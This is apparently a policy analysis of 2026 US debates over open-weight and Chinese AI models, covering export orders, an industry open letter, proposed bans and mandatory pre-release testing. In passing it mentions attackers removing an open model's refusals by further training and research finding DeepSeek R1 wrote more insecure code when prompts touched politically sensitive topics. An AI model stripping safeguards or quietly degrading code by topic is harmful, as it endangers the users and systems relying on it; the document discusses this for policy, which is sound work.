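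The NTIA's advice to monitor open models was sensible when there was hardly any evidence, and CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are the kind of monitoring it had in mind. But if monitoring shows that a published model is dangerous, the government can only restrict later models, because it can't take back the one already published.

The Commerce Department took a similar approach in its diffusion rule of January 2025, which did not restrict open weights. Four months later, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule. According to an article on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' work, the department never formally removed the text from its regulations and could start enforcing it again without notice.

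### The June order against closed models

The first major US restriction of 2026 affected closed models. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released only days before. The letter required the company to get an export licence before making either model available to any foreigner, anywhere. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Anthropic took both models offline for everyone because screening every user was too complicated.

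A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners". Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, but only approved US institutions could use Mythos. Meanwhile, OpenAI accepted a similar limit on GPT-5.6, its latest model at the time, and agreed to offer it only to customers the government had cleared. The Commerce Department never published the order in the Federal Register, where US agencies announce their rules.

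Businesses that had built products on Fable lost access overnight. President Macron of France warned at the G7 summit that the US would harm its own AI companies if it could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the same month, and anyone who downloaded it could keep using it whatever the US or Chinese government decided.

Dawn reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. Most of that fall probably came before the order, so lower prices are a more likely explanation than fear of another shutdown.

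### Kimi K3 and the open letter

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Four days after the launch, news reports described a revived push within the Trump administration to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining restricted NVIDIA chips and of distilling American models.

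On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter. The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defended distillation as an ordinary technique and called for targeted legal action against companies that use it unlawfully. The letter doesn't mention China.

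Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August, the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon but not Anthropic.

### The August exemption and the position in December

On 4 August, White House officials told leading US AI companies that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt from government testing under a new safety framework, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The framework follows a June executive order that set up a voluntary programme for companies to submit their most advanced models.

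The exemption had limited practical effect, because the US couldn't have forced Moonshot to join a voluntary programme and CAISI can test public weights without asking anyone. But the exemption was a political defeat for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wanted mandatory tests for both open and closed models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that formal regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it went through.

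As of early December, US officials had not restricted private companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. As of mid-October, they had also not put any company on the Entity List, the government's export blacklist, over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhipu was already on the list for other reasons, which limits what American firms can export to it but doesn't stop them from downloading GLM-5.2.

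The existing limits apply to the government itself. A Department of Homeland Security order bars DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies' systems. On 20 November, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republicans who chair the two House committees behind the joint report, recommended banning all Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also want operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, to remove the models from sensitive functions.

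The administration is considering a milder measure that would require companies such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service, to say on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The government might have to make the same disclosure, since Reuters reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

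Congress has several proposals on open releases but has not passed a law. In September it advanced a bill to promote US open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). A draft of the FRONTIER Act would set federal safety standards for powerful models and let states enforce laws that are at least as strict (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

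Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Garbarino and Moolenaar will lose their chairs in January. Their recommendations may then be dropped, although concern about China is common in both parties.

### Openness as protection against an off switch

The letter's signatories argue that open weights let more companies compete, lower prices and give customers control over their data and software. They also call a small number of closed models "single points of failure". The June order is good evidence for this, because Fable's customers lost the model for almost three weeks through no fault of their own. That can't happen to a company with its own copy of K3.

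Researchers also have reason to want open models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

The counterargument is that if nobody can switch a model off, nobody can fix every copy of it either. The signatories accept that developers lose control of the weights and that altered copies are hard to trace, but they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after its break-in supports their argument on hacking, at least for well-staffed companies.

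The argument looks weaker in biology. In a statement Anthropic published in late July, Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years. Nobody has shown that an open model can do this, but if one could, giving defenders the same model wouldn't make up for the difference in time.

Many signatories would profit from more open models. NVIDIA sells chips to companies that run their own models, and Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services. DoorDash, the food delivery company, signed the letter and runs some internal tasks on Kimi. According to Tom's Hardware, none of the first 25 signatories sold a closed frontier model, so restrictions on open models would have helped their competitors. OpenAI's later signature is harder to explain this way, but The Decoder's *US reportedly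 favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models.

Most of the benefits of openness don't depend on releasing the most dangerous models. A company that wants cheap customer service, for example, doesn't need a model that can break into networks. The main disagreement is over how capable a model has to be before the risks outweigh these benefits, and who should decide.

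### The same tests for open and closed models

Amodei says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thinks a ban on their use by US businesses would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals, who probably don't operate as legitimate businesses. Instead, he wants mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model is released, whether open or closed. Less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

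This approach fits the evidence better than a rule based on openness alone, because it would distinguish harmless open models from dangerous ones. It would also use experiments to determine whether a particular release helps attackers more than defenders.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, sees a risk of "regulatory capture", in which large companies get rules that keep smaller competitors out. Anthropic sells only closed models and faces price pressure from Chinese models, so it would gain if tests delayed open releases. Exempting less capable models answers part of this objection, but a company that wants to challenge Anthropic has to build a capable model, which would still need testing. When Axios reported on the dispute in July, the US had no detailed safety standards on which to base such a test.

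It is also unclear what "the same test" means. A tester could judge a closed model with its filters on, because that is how the public uses it. The fair equivalent for an open model is the version a determined attacker could produce by removing its refusals and training it further. OpenAI tried to build such a version of GPT-OSS-120B. Two models with equal abilities could then get different results, and the open one would usually do worse. The difference would fairly reflect the risk, though developers of open models would probably say the test amounts to a ban.

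The other difficulty is jurisdiction. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that China wouldn't want models as capable as Mythos to be open. For now, however, China's draft export rules would give new open releases an automatic licence.

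### Bans on particular models

Supporters of bans compare Chinese models with Huawei network equipment. US phone companies bought the equipment because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Garbarino and Moolenaar fear that American businesses will come to depend on Chinese AI in the same way, and that adapted copies of the models will be harder to find than the Huawei equipment was.

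They also worry about how the models behave. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned topics sensitive to the Chinese government. That doesn't show that anyone planted the flaws, but it's a good reason to keep the model away from a power station's software. CAISI has also found that Chinese models repeat the Chinese government's positions on history and politics, even when they run on American computers.

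The comparison with Huawei is limited because a phone network needs its supplier for repairs and updates, while a downloaded model keeps working without Moonshot and sends nothing to China unless its user sets it up to do so. Users can also retrain it. A business could still become dependent on Moonshot, since after adapting its software to Kimi it will probably want the next version, on whatever terms Moonshot sets.

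A ban on ordinary commercial use would also cost American companies money and leave them without a good substitute. The House committees themselves found that the US lacks an open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance. Amazon released Ergo eleven days after the committees' report, and a vice president in its chips division said the company was filling a gap in the market, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026). Amazon, NVIDIA and other American developers of open models would gain customers from a ban on Chinese ones, as would OpenAI and Anthropic. The committees consulted leading AI developers during their investigation, so some of the evidence came from companies with a stake in the outcome.

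The case for a ban is much stronger in military systems, government networks and critical infrastructure, where a hidden flaw could do the most damage and the buyer can afford a more expensive alternative.

### What each measure can do once copies are public

| Measure | Copies already public | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Recall or takedown order | Become harder to find, but stay on private computers | The developer may publish less |
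| Ban on hosting by cloud companies | Users without their own servers have to switch or go abroad | The developer loses income from hosts |
| Ban in sensitive systems | Operators can remove copies they know about | Operators avoid them from the start |
| Disclosure by businesses | Stay in use, but are easier to find and replace | Some companies may choose other models |
| Chip controls and action against distillation | No effect | Could make the next model weaker or later |
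| Mandatory tests before release | No effect | Could delay a dangerous model if the developer cooperates |

Just Security's article proposes testing Chinese models and using the results to decide which ones American companies may host. The Commerce Department could do this with the powers it used in 2024 to prohibit software from the Russian company Kaspersky. A hosting ban would most affect the largest models, which few customers can run themselves, and would barely affect a model that fits on a laptop. Hosts in other countries could still serve American users over the internet.

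Moonshot's licence gives the US another way to act against K3, because large cloud companies can't sell access to the model without Moonshot's agreement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested that the Treasury might sanction companies that unlawfully distil American models. If it sanctioned Moonshot, US cloud companies probably couldn't sign that agreement, and they could lose the right to host K3 without any rule that mentions AI models. Sanctioning the developer of GLM-5.2 wouldn't have the same effect, because that model's MIT licence doesn't require an agreement.

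Disclosure is the least burdensome of these measures and would leave every model available. Its value depends on businesses knowing which models they run, so companies such as Anysphere would have to tell their customers which base model they used. Customers could then find out within hours whether a serious flaw discovered in Kimi affected them.

Tests must take place before release to identify a dangerous open model while its developer still has the only copy. AISI and CAISI tested K3 in the eleven days between its launch and the release of its weights, but neither could have stopped Moonshot from publishing the weights if the results had been worse.
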